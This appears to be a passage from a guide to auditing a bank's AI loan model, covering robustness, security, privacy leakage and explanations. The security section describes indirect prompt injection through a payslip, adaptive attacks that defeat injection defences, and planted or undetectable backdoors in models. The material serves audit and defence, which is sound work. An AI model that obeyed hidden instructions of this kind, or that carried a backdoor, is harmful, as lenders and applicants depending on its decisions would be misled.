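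Yes-or-no answers are harder still, since random noise might turn "no" into 0.3 of a "yes". *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports guaranteed radii of at most 0.15 for records of network traffic, so small that no change within them could flip a yes-or-no field. Such a guarantee does not cover an applicant who changes one yes-or-no answer, although the paper argues that these fields are safer than the radius suggests.

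*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate guarantees for numerical and categorical inputs cannot simply be combined, because two changes that are harmless alone may reverse a decision together. The paper offers a joint guarantee that covers a set number of changed categories and numerical changes within a set distance, and tests it on tabular data and on images with text.

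For the loan model, a direct search is probably more useful. A decision tree's output changes only at certain values of each input, so the auditor can check every effect of changing one field by testing one value in each interval between them. Changing three fields together, with 20 intervals each, requires testing 8,000 combinations per applicant, which is manageable. Changing all 25 fields would require about 847 billion, even with only three intervals per field, so the auditor has to decide first which errors are plausible.

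### Requirements for a robustness audit

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* attempts to establish what any robustness audit should cover. It derives 43 requirements from 74 studies, selected from 2,890 screened records. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated each requirement on a five-point scale. They agreed or strongly agreed in 81 percent of the ratings, and every requirement got at least 72 percent agreement.

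The auditor should state which conditions the audit excludes, check that the data cover rare but important cases, and compare results across relevant groups. If developers try to fix a weakness, the auditor should test the model again, because using a recommended training method doesn't prove that it worked, and check whether the change made the model less accurate or less fair.

The researchers added a 44th requirement, on models, data and services from other organisations, in response to practitioners' comments. For the loan bank, this would mean finding out what happens if the credit bureau changes how it reports missed payments. If the bureau refuses to explain its methods, the auditor should say how that limits the conclusion.

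The list is a good check against omissions, but the survey is weak evidence that following it improves audits. Only 8 percent of those invited responded. About 80 percent of the final sample had assessed robustness for three years or less, and another, smaller group had never assessed it. It's also easy to agree that audits should be well documented and use good data. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the requirements in real audits.

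### Changes that nobody listed

Nobody can list every future change, which is a serious objection to all these tests. In 2020, an auditor might have tested a loan model against a sharp rise in unemployment. Few would have thought to combine it with government income support and widespread payment holidays, which kept many people who lost their jobs from defaulting.

Monitoring is the usual answer to changes that testing does not cover. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* calls for continuous monitoring with thresholds set in advance, and for a new assessment when the model, the data or the conditions of use change significantly. This division of work is reasonable, since the bank can notice the effects of a change it did not predict.

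But monitoring can limit the damage only after it has begun. Suppose an unforeseen change raises the true default rate from 4 to 6 percent while the model's estimates stay the same. The bank makes about 2,900 loans a month, so each month's loans lead to about 58 unexpected defaults, which cost $350,000. If the bank waits a year for the first complete outcomes, the total reaches $4.2 million. If missed early payments reveal the problem after four months, the total is about $1.4 million.

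Monitoring helps even less when a change makes the model too strict, because the bank sees no outcomes for the people the model rejects unless it approves some of them at random.

The auditor should therefore treat detection speed as part of the robustness claim. For the loan model, one criterion could be that the bank compares early missed payments with its forecast every month, and that within two weeks of a breach a named manager either tightens the cutoff or records why not.

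## Testing security against attackers

A security test has to allow for attackers who choose their inputs after seeing how the model and its defences respond, so average performance on ordinary applications is a poor guide. Suppose one unusual combination of entries wrongly produces an approval and occurs in 1 of every 10,000 applications, or about five a year. That is too few to affect the AUC or a calibration test. If a broker discovers the combination and uses it for 300 clients, a quarter of whom default, the bank loses about $300,000 after counting its earnings from the other 225, even though the model is as accurate as before on everyone else's applications.

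### The main kinds of attack

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the standard classification of attacks on AI. It sorts them by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Four of its classes matter most for security testing. Attacks that extract personal data need privacy tests instead.

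| Attack (NIST's term) | Auditor's question for the loan model | What the auditor measures |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading inputs (evasion) | Can a broker turn refusals into approvals without changing the applicants' real circumstances? | Share of refused applications that a tester gets approved, and the attempts needed |
| Corrupted training data (poisoning) | Who can influence the loan records behind the next version? | Change in the estimates after the auditor alters a set number of records in a test copy and retrains |
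| Copying the model (model extraction) | Can a competitor rebuild the model from its answers? | Agreement between copy and original on new applications, for a given number of queries |
| Hidden instructions in text (indirect prompt injection) | Does a language model read any documents that applicants supply? | Share of test documents whose hidden instructions change the result |

Inputs designed to mislead a model can be simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector was unsure about, researchers found 100 designed to mislead it with techniques such as cropping or blurring images. An auditor who tests only mathematically optimised attacks could miss simple attacks like these.

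The known cases of corrupted training data mostly involve systems that keep learning from their users, such as Gmail's spam filter, which attackers targeted with millions of emails. The loan model learns from the bank's own loans, so an outsider would have to take out many real loans to influence it. An employee who can edit the loan records is a more plausible threat, so the auditor should check who can edit them and whether every change is logged.

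A copied model also makes other attacks easier. The attacker can practise on the copy without appearing in the bank's logs, then submit only the applications that worked. The bank can limit queries or look for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around both measures.

The loan model reads only numbers and categories, so hidden instructions cannot affect it directly. They could still affect its decisions if the bank used a language model to read payslips and fill in the income field. Language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so an applicant could hide text in a payslip instructing the language model to report a higher income. Such an attack could do more damage if the language model also had permission to act, as AI agents do.

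### The threat model

A security result is hard to interpret without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. For example, a broker might want approvals for clients whom a bank would rightly refuse. The broker knows the application form, sees only whether the bank approves each application, and can submit 200 a year. A former developer with the same goal and a stolen copy of the model can inspect every decision tree in it and try millions of applications unnoticed. The developer might find a way to get bad applications approved in an afternoon, even if the broker had failed for years.

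Vassilev and colleagues call the developer's position "white-box" and the broker's "black-box", with "gray-box" for anything in between. White-box tests assume an unusually well-informed attacker, but they show how much harm an attack could do. Black-box attacks can take surprisingly few queries, with recent methods typically needing fewer than 1,000 to mislead a classifier. If that figure held for the loan model, a broker working alone would need up to five years, or up to one year if five brokers shared their results.

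The threat model should also define what counts as a successful attack. In network security, researchers found that attack methods from image recognition produced examples that could not exist in real traffic. Similarly, a test of the loan model should not count an applicant with a negative age as a successful attack. An applicant who pays off a credit card to qualify is not attacking the model either, because the applicant really has become a better risk.

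### What 300 failed attempts establish

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts to get refused applications approved, and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is:

(1 − p)^300

If each attack attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent. Higher success rates make this result even less likely, so after 300 failed attempts the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1 percent. For n attempts without a success, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

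The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that future attempts resemble the tester's, but an attacker has no reason to meet either assumption. Suppose three fields on the form are easy to falsify, each has 20 possible entries, and only one of the 8,000 combinations would get a particular applicant approved. A tester who tries 300 combinations at random has less than a 4 percent chance of finding it. The upper limit of 1 percent is correct, since the true rate for random attempts is 1 in 8,000.

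But if the attacker can see the estimated default probability after each attempt, and each correct entry lowers it, the attacker can find the correct entries one field at a time. This always succeeds within 60 attempts. Hiding the score from applicants removes this feedback, but lenders still have to explain refusals, and a detailed explanation may reveal some of the same information.

### Attackers who adapt

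Fixed tests can overstate how well a defence protects a language model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although success rates had been near zero in most of the original evaluations.

Later studies found similar gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which the attacker revises after seeing the results. Defences that did well against the fixed attacks let through up to 50 percent of the adaptive ones. The comparison used 40 cases selected for their vulnerability, so the rate across all cases would presumably be lower.

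*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that use websites. When attackers adapted their methods to one defence, their success rate rose from 15.9 to 80.6 percent. Against another, it rose only from 70.4 to 74.1 percent, but that defence had already failed to stop most of the fixed attacks. A small increase therefore doesn't prove that a defence is strong.

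An adaptive test can also be too weak. Attacks generated by the benchmark *AutoDojo* (2026) sometimes succeeded less often than a standard fixed attack, mostly against weak defences. It makes sense for auditors to run both kinds of test and report the higher success rate, along with how much effort the testers spent.

Some defences hold up better against adaptive attacks. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), one defence stopped 94 percent of fixed attacks and 87 percent of adaptive ones. The adaptive test had only 30 scenarios, though. If the defence held in 26 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 69 to 96 percent.

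These percentages don't show how often the loan model would fail, but the problem of defences failing under attack is older than language models. Vassilev and colleagues describe one project that defeated 13 published defences against misleading inputs, and another that bypassed 10 methods of detecting such inputs. They still consider testing worthwhile, because it can close off the easier attacks and leave only those that need more skill or effort than most attackers can manage.

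The statistics become meaningful again if the auditor counts applications instead of attempts. For example, the auditor could draw 100 refused applications at random and give an adaptive tester up to 200 attempts on each. If the tester gets none of them approved, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share of refused applications the tester could get approved is about 3 percent. Attempts on the same application can depend on each other, because the auditor samples applications, not attempts. The tester should develop the method on other applications first. The limit applies only to that method and budget, so a better attacker might succeed far more often.

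### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Sometimes the attacker is the model's developer. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with secret knowledge change a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can guarantee approval of any application by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, and can sell this service to applicants.

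One backdoor construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, a cryptographic way to prove who wrote a message. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which nobody can feasibly forge without the key. An auditor who can only submit applications and see the answers therefore has no practical way to find even one application that reveals the backdoor. This guarantee does not cover an auditor who reads the model's code, where a signature check would probably look odd among several hundred decision trees.

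For certain other models, even full access to the weights and training data is not enough to detect a backdoor. The company uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, even with this access, no efficient test can distinguish the result from a model trained without tampering, assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. The proofs cover a method called random Fourier features and neural networks with one hidden layer, not boosted trees. They do not cover an auditor with unlimited computing power, so Vassilev and colleagues overstate the result when they call these backdoors "information-theoretically" undetectable.

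*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that in the random Fourier features construction, an ordinary attacker without the key can do better than the person who planted the backdoor. The paper's own construction gives the planter an advantage, works in some deep networks, and is nearly impossible to detect even with unlimited computing power. It requires a first layer of fixed random numbers and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. This backdoor also has a different effect, making very different inputs produce almost the same output.

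Auditors can search for cruder backdoors, with mixed results. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on a US intelligence research programme that tested backdoor detectors on models the detectors' developers had not seen. In a round on large language models, the four best detectors had a perfect AUC of 1. On 12 extra models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the worst of the four did about as well as random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Detectors also raised false alarms about clean models that had learned accidental shortcuts from their data. A scan that finds nothing is therefore some evidence against familiar backdoors, but no evidence against the undetectable kind.

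### Controlling how the model is trained

If inspecting the finished model can't rule out a backdoor, the bank can try to control how the model is made. Tampering with the random numbers works only if the outside company chooses them, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply them and require proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. They acknowledge that producing this proof takes much more work than the training. The approach is also better suited to a company that provides only computing power than to one hired for its expertise.

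Because the loan model is small, the auditor can use a simpler solution, which is to inspect the training code and have the bank retrain the model on its own computers with new random numbers. The bank must then use the retrained version to decide applications, because testing it gives no protection if the original stays in use.

Retraining does not remove corrupted records, since the new model learns from the same data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels in the training data, a defender can also learn its secret signal. The model has to learn the signal from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. The cryptographic backdoors that Kaneko discusses enter through the random numbers or the weights instead, which is a good reason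 to control both. But the proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the signal, so it does not help an auditor discover that a backdoor exists.

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands without seeing the germs. One of their methods queries the suspect model at random points and combines the answers, so that a few corrupted ones have little effect. Their guarantees hold only if the true relationship between inputs and outcomes is close to a simple form, such as a linear formula. If loan defaults followed such a formula, a bank could probably estimate it without hiring an outside company.

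Reese and colleagues conclude that no single safeguard is enough, and recommend combining filtering and continuous monitoring with checks on where data and models came from. For the loan model, the auditor should find out who can edit the training records, who chose the random numbers, and whether the file in use has the same digital fingerprint as the approved one. The bank's own developers could plant a backdoor as easily as an outside company, so nobody who trains the model should be able to release it alone.

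## Testing whether a model leaks private data

Anyone who can edit the bank's loan records can usually read them too, so an auditor can reuse the results of the security check on training data access in the privacy audit. The privacy audit also covers whether the bank had a lawful basis, such as consent, for training on its borrowers' records, and whether it deletes the records on time. The auditor can check both with contracts and logs, much as for any other database.

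A model can reveal personal data even when a bank handles its records perfectly. Suppose the bank deletes a borrower's file after five years, as promised. If the loan model partly memorised that loan, someone who knows the loan's details might still be able to tell from the model's scores that this person once borrowed from the bank.

Conversely, a company may train a model on unlawfully processed data and then make the model anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers this case in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). In the EDPB's view, the GDPR would not apply to the later use of such a model if the company can show that this use involves no personal data. The training would still have been unlawful, so an auditor needs separate findings on how the bank handles data and on what the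 model leaks.

### Membership inference

The basic test for leakage is membership inference, in which a tester tries to work out whether someone's record was in the training data. For the loan model, a correct "yes" reveals that the person borrowed from this bank between 2021 and 2023. If the bank had trained the model only on borrowers in debt counselling, it would also reveal that the person had been in counselling. Membership inference is also a step in attacks that recover whole records.

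A prediction about someone is not necessarily a leak. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) describe a bank that learns from old loan data which kinds of borrower tend to default, then applies this to a new applicant. The applicant was never in the data, so the prediction does not leak their record. The draft suggests comparing what can be inferred about a person with and without their record in the original data as one way to recognise a leak.

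*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a hypothesis test to infer whether a record was in a model's training data. The null hypothesis is that it was not. The tester trains many copies of the model, half with the record and half without, and checks which group the model being tested resembles more.

For an unusual loan that ended in default, copies of the loan model trained without it might estimate a default probability of about 5 percent, and copies trained with it about 8 percent, because their trees have partly adapted to it. Carlini and colleagues convert each probability p to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), a scale on which the results roughly follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation on this scale is 0.2 in both groups and the bank's own model gives 8 percent, that result is about 23 times as likely if the loan was in the training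 data as if it was not. The tester flags the loan as a member of the training data if this ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

To run this attack, the tester needs the full record, the outcome of the loan, the model's score and enough similar data to train the copies. A bank employee or another lender that licenses the model might have all of these, but a curious neighbour is unlikely to.

### Why average accuracy misleads

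Researchers used to judge these attacks by their average accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members, which can hide serious leaks. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1 percent of people and guesses at random for everyone else, while the second is right 50.05 percent of the time for everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is practically useless, while the first would expose 120 of the loan model's 120,000 borrowers with certainty.

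An attack's overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of privacy risk. One simple attack flags the records with the smallest prediction errors, on the assumption that a model fits its training examples best. Against an image classifier, it was right about 60 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent of the time among the 1 percent of images it ranked as most likely to be training data. The attack was good at identifying images that the model had not been trained on, which does not compromise anyone's privacy.

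Auditors therefore report the attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags). Carlini and colleagues suggested a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent or less, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes such measures as typical.

False positives matter because most people are not in the training data. Suppose an outsider has the details of 1.2 million people, including all 120,000 borrowers. An attack that flags 6 percent of members and 1 percent of non-members would flag 7,200 borrowers and 10,800 other people, so a flagged person would have only a 40 percent chance of being a borrower. If the false-positive rate were 0.1 percent, the chance would be 87 percent.

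### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of training. The training method must involve chance, usually because the developers add random noise. Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular person and the other does not. The method is differentially private, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if for every such pair and every set S of possible models:

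P(model in S, with one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, with the other) + δ

A small ε means the person's presence hardly changes the probabilities. The δ is a small allowance for exceptions, such as one in a million.

An auditor can derive a test from this definition. Let S be all the models for which a given attack would flag this person's record. If the record was in the training data, the probability of getting such a model is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore:

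TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The table shows what this means when δ is practically zero. The last column is for an outsider who initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a neighbour was among the borrowers.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest certainty after seeing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.16% | 15% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 45% |
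| 4 | 55 | 5.5% | 86% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

A bank that advertises "differential privacy" with an ε of 8 guarantees very little, although its model may leak much less than the guarantee allows.

### Measuring a lower limit on epsilon

Rearranging the inequality shows how large ε must be to allow the results of an attack:

ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) ÷ FPR]

Suppose the auditor runs the attack on 1,000 loans from the training data and 1,000 that the developers held back at random. The attack flags 60 of the training loans (6%) and 10 of the held-back loans (1%) as training data. With δ near zero, ε is at least ln(6 ÷ 1), or about 1.8.

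This estimate ignores sampling error. Auditors often allow for it with Clopper-Pearson limits, which come directly from the binomial distribution and suit small counts. The lower limit for the true-positive rate is 4.6 percent, because at that rate the chance of 60 or more flags in 1,000 would be 2.5 percent. The upper limit for the false-positive rate is 1.8 percent, because at that rate the chance of 10 or fewer flags would also be 2.5 percent. Each limit has at most a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, so the auditor can be at least 95 percent confident that both hold. If they do, ε is at least about 0.9, half the first estimate.

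If the loan model's developers had claimed an ε of 0.5, this result would contradict that claim, and the auditor would look for a mistake in their proof or software. They made no such claim, so although the auditor can still measure leakage, there is no proven maximum to compare it with.

The number of records also caps the result, even when every guess is right (*UniAud*, 2025). If the attack classified all 2,000 loans correctly, the same calculation would give a lower limit of only 5.6.

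### Auditing with one training run

The Clopper-Pearson calculation assumes that the 2,000 results are independent, but they all come from one trained model. An accident of training, such as a tree that singles out a rare postcode, could expose dozens of borrowers at once, much as a recession causes many defaults at once, so the confidence limits may be too narrow. Differential privacy is defined over repeated runs of the same method, so auditors traditionally trained the model hundreds of times, with and without a chosen record. This is feasible for the loan model but extremely expensive for a large language model.

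*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a way to replace the independence assumption. Before training, the auditor flips a coin for each record in a set to decide whether to include it. The developers then train the model once. The auditor uses the model's answers to guess each coin flip, and may skip records they are unsure about.

Before training, each record has a 50 percent chance of being included. If the method is differentially private and δ is zero, seeing the model can change the odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so no guess can have a better chance of being right than:

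e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1)

For an ε of 1, the auditor has at most a 73 percent chance of correctly guessing whether a given record was included in training. The coin flips that decide which records are included are independent, so this limit applies to each record even if the auditor already knows how all the other coins landed. The records may influence each other during training, so the results of the attack may not be independent, but a large number of correct guesses is still no more likely than it would be with independent guesses at that maximum rate.

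For example, the auditor might flip a coin for each of 1,000 loans, guess only the 200 clearest cases and get 150 right. A success rate of 75 percent corresponds to an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1. After allowing for chance, the 95 percent lower confidence limit on ε is about 0.8.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier whose ε was proven to be at most 4, and found a lower limit of 1.8. The auditor had access to the model's weights throughout training. An auditor who sees only the finished model generally gets a lower figure. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) notes that one-run audits with so little access do not yet come close to the true value.

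The same paper found a flaw in how researchers reported one-run results. Steinke and colleagues had calculated a limit for several different numbers of guesses and reported the largest, which makes the result more likely to be inflated by chance. With a valid correction, the limit was 34 percent smaller where the theoretical ε was 1, and 13 percent smaller where it was 8. The mistake is easy to repeat, since the audit tool *PrivacyGuard* (2025) also describes the setting with the highest ε as optimal. An auditor can avoid this by fixing the number of guesses in advance, or by choosing it on one set of records and measuring the result on another.

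At the loan bank, the auditor could arrange the coin flips before the next retraining. Leaving out about 500 of 120,000 loans would hardly affect the model's accuracy. For a model already in use, when it is too late to flip coins, *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes comparing existing members and non-members and correcting for other differences between them. This method resembles an observational study rather than a randomised medical trial, so its result depends on whether the correction has captured every relevant difference.

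### What a failed attack leaves open

All these tests give a lower limit on leakage, because an attack may fail either because the model is safe or because the attack is weak. Carlini and colleagues ran several attacks on the same kind of image classifier. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the simple attack based on prediction errors found practically none of the training-set members, while their own attack found 8.4 percent. An auditor who used only the simple attack might have reported no leakage.

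The test result also depends on which records the auditor chooses. Suppose the loan model completely exposes 120 of its 120,000 borrowers and protects everyone else. A random sample of 1,000 members has a 37 percent chance of including none of the 120. If it includes one or two, they will be hard to tell apart from lucky guesses. The auditor should therefore also test the people most likely to stand out, such as a borrower with a very high income in a poor postcode. The auditor can also add artificial records, known as canaries, that are deliberately easy to recognise. These show how badly the training method can leak, though real borrowers may be less exposed.

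Only a mathematical proof can put an upper limit on leakage, but the proof covers the training method as described, and the software may not match that description. Asking for both a proof and an audit makes sense when a model learns from very sensitive data, although the noise added to provide the guarantee usually reduces accuracy somewhat, especially for small groups.

### Tests that only detected the date

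Some tests report leakage that isn't there. To test whether a language model has memorized particular texts, researchers need texts that were in its training data and comparable texts that were not. Developers often keep their training data secret, so some researchers assumed that older texts were in it and compared them with texts written after the model was trained. But the newer texts mention new events and people, so an attack can separate the two groups by date without using any information from the model.

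The clearest evidence of this problem comes from "blind" methods, which use only the texts and never query the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods can do far better than published attacks on the same benchmarks. If a method can score well on a privacy test without using the model, a good score is no evidence that the model leaks. Differences in source or topic cause the same problem, which *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) describes for models that work with images and text.

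These benchmarks remain in use because there are few alternatives. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) includes WikiMIA and a newer version of it because few other benchmarks work for OpenAI's closed models, though it acknowledges that both probably contain a shift in dates. That choice is understandable for comparing attacks, but the results would be a poor basis for an audit finding that a company's model leaks.

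Wang and colleagues found a cleaner way to compare members with non-members. Some developers publish their training data along with copies of the model saved partway through training. For each copy, members are the texts the model had already processed, and non-members are the texts it was due to process later. Both come from the same distribution, so date and topic should not reveal which texts are members. The method works only for models as open as the Pythia and OLMo families that they tested.

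*OLMo-Detect* (2026) instead matches members and non-members on text quality, period and vocabulary. It also includes a deliberately mismatched version, so researchers can measure how much an attack benefits from differences in these features. It compares 15 attacks on models of up to 32 billion parameters. But it reports true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, 50 times the level that Carlini and colleagues recommended. An attack that looks successful at 5 percent could still fail to identify anyone with confidence.

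An auditor of the loan model could make the same mistake by comparing training loans from 2021 to 2023 with new loans from 2024. Incomes and loan amounts rise with inflation, so the year can be inferred from the records alone. The auditor can check for this by training a simple classifier to separate the two groups without using the loan model's scores. If this classifier also flags 6 percent of members and 1 percent of non-members, the attack provides no evidence of leakage.

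### When a model counts as anonymous

The results of these tests matter under European law because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. In December 2024, in response to a question from the Irish data protection authority, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

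Authorities may expect less testing of a model that only a bank's employees can use than of one that anybody can download.

A successful attack can refute a claim of anonymity fairly easily. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, which were open for comment until 30 October 2026, a technique can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, but whoever uses it must be able to tell which answer to trust. In one example, someone tries to infer the salaries of all the employees in an organisation and gets one right but cannot tell whose, which does not count as a successful identification. This is close to the reasoning of Carlini and colleagues, because an attack's positive answers can be trusted when it produces few false positives.

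Showing that a model is anonymous is much harder. The EDPB says that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. A test on a sample is also weak evidence about "any data subject", as the example of the 120 exposed borrowers shows. And the opinion gives no numerical limit for "insignificant". If an attack raises an outsider's certainty about a neighbour from 10 to 40 percent, the auditor can report those figures, but whether that is insignificant is a legal judgement.

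Differential privacy with a small ε comes closest to what the EDPB wants, because it protects every person in the data, even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The EDPB's opinion mentions it as a technique that authorities should look for, but does not treat any single measure as conclusive. The EDPB also expects documents such as risk assessments and reports on who tested the model, when and how.

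France's data protection authority, the CNIL, takes a similar view. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* says that a company claiming its model is anonymous must document why re-identification is very unlikely, in most cases with the results of attack tests. The CNIL is also leading an 18-month project, described in *PANAME*, to build a shared software library that would make such tests cheaper and more consistent. Common tools would make audits easier to compare, although companies might then tune their models to resist only the attacks in the library.

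If the loan bank operated in the EU and could not show that its model was anonymous, it could still use the model, but it would have to treat it as containing personal data, have a lawful basis for using it and limit who can access it. Another lender that wanted to license the model would need to check whether the bank had trained it lawfully. The bank would also need to repeat its tests periodically because, according to the draft guidelines, re-identification tends to get easier over time and AI agents are likely to reduce the effort further.

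## Testing whether decisions can be explained

Explicability requires the bank to tell some outsiders more about a model, even though privacy tests limit what outsiders can learn from it. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) reduces 47 principles from six documents on AI ethics to five. It takes four from medical ethics and adds explicability as the fifth. Explicability includes both intelligibility (how a system works) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works).

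The bank needs to be able to explain a refusal, and it needs staff with the authority to correct errors behind it. Telling an applicant that high debts led to the refusal does the applicant little good if nobody at the bank can correct a wrong debt figure.

Sources define "interpretability" and "explainability" in conflicting ways. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, uses "interpretability" for how well a person can understand a model's inner workings and "explainability" for how well someone can explain its output. It notes that NIST's definitions are almost the reverse. *The Need for Standardised Explainability* (Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) treats explainability as the more demanding of the two. An audit report therefore has to define its terms. Under the Basel definitions, a short list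 of lending rules is interpretable, while the loan model is at best explainable, using a separate tool. Transparency concerns what the bank discloses. The bank could be very transparent by publishing all of its several hundred decision trees, yet not make any refusal easier to understand.

### Who needs the explanation

As part of the review of conceptual soundness, a validator checks whether the model's logic makes sense across all applications. For example, the estimated default probability should not fall when debts rise. The auditor can test this by raising the debts on 5,000 applications and counting how often the estimate falls.

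An applicant wants to find mistakes in the decision about them or learn what would have changed it. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the result, such as "we would have approved your loan if your debts had been $3,000 lower". The auditor can check this by entering the lower figure and rerunning the model. The best way to find out whether applicants understand the explanation is to show it to some of them.

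A supervisor needs evidence that the bank understands its model and that someone is accountable for it. The auditor could pick 20 complaints, ask the bank to reproduce each score and the reasons for it from its records, and trace who handled each complaint. If the responsible manager cannot reverse a decision or suspend the model, no one is accountable in practice.

### Shapley attributions

The most popular tools divide credit for a prediction among the inputs. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

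Suppose a model estimates a 15 percent probability of default for an applicant who has just started a job (A) and has high debts (B). For an otherwise identical applicant, it estimates 5 percent with neither feature, 9 percent with A alone and 7 percent with B alone. The two features together add 10 percentage points, and the problem is how to divide these between A and B.

If the estimate starts at 5 percent, adding input A first raises it by 4 points, and then adding B raises it by 6. In the other order, B adds 2 points and A adds 8. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, so A's value is (4 + 8) ÷ 2 = 6 points and B's is (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4. With 25 inputs there are about 34 million combinations to evaluate, so the software either estimates the average from a sample or uses shortcuts based on the structure of decision trees.

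The result depends on the baseline, meaning the applicant with whom the tool compares this one:

| Comparison applicant | Estimate for that applicant | Points for the new job | Points for the debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long in the job, low debts | 5% | 6 | 4 |
| New in the job, low debts | 9% | 0 | 6 |
| Long in the job, high debts | 7% | 8 | 0 |

All three rows correctly describe the same model and the same applicant, but the new job is the main reason for the refusal in the first row and not a reason in the second. In practice the baseline is usually an average over many people, so the choice of baseline is harder to notice, though it matters just as much.

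Shapley values are also a poor guide to what an applicant should change. If the applicant paid off their high debts, the model's estimate would fall to 9 percent, below the 10 percent cutoff, and the bank would approve the loan. But an applicant who reads that the debts added 4 points might expect the estimate to fall only to 11 percent. A counterfactual would show that paying off the debts is enough to get the loan.

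### Four tests of an explanation

An explanation has fidelity if it correctly describes what the model does. Researchers can measure fidelity by explaining a model whose workings they already know. *A Framework for Auditing Multilevel Models using Explainability Methods* uses an insurance model that multiplies three inputs (age, body mass index and number of children) by known weights. It compares those weights with the output of two tools, SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on slightly altered copies of one case. SHAP got the direction of an input's effect wrong 3 to 9 percent of the time, depending on the region, and LIME about 60 percent of the time.

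LIME did worse than a coin toss at identifying whether an input raised or lowered the prediction, which suggests that it used a different baseline from the model's weights as well as making errors. A positive weight on age measures its effect from zero, so any age raises the prediction. LIME's standard software compares a person with other age groups, so it may report that being 25 lowers the prediction. LIME ranked inputs by the size of their effect about as well as SHAP did, so a test of ranking alone would have missed the problem.

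Under the framework, a tool passes if it gets fewer than 10 percent of directions wrong. This seems too lenient for refusal letters. With 15,000 refusals a year and four reasons in each letter, an error rate of 10 percent would mean 6,000 wrong reasons a year. The number could be lower, because the errors may mostly affect inputs too minor to appear in a letter.

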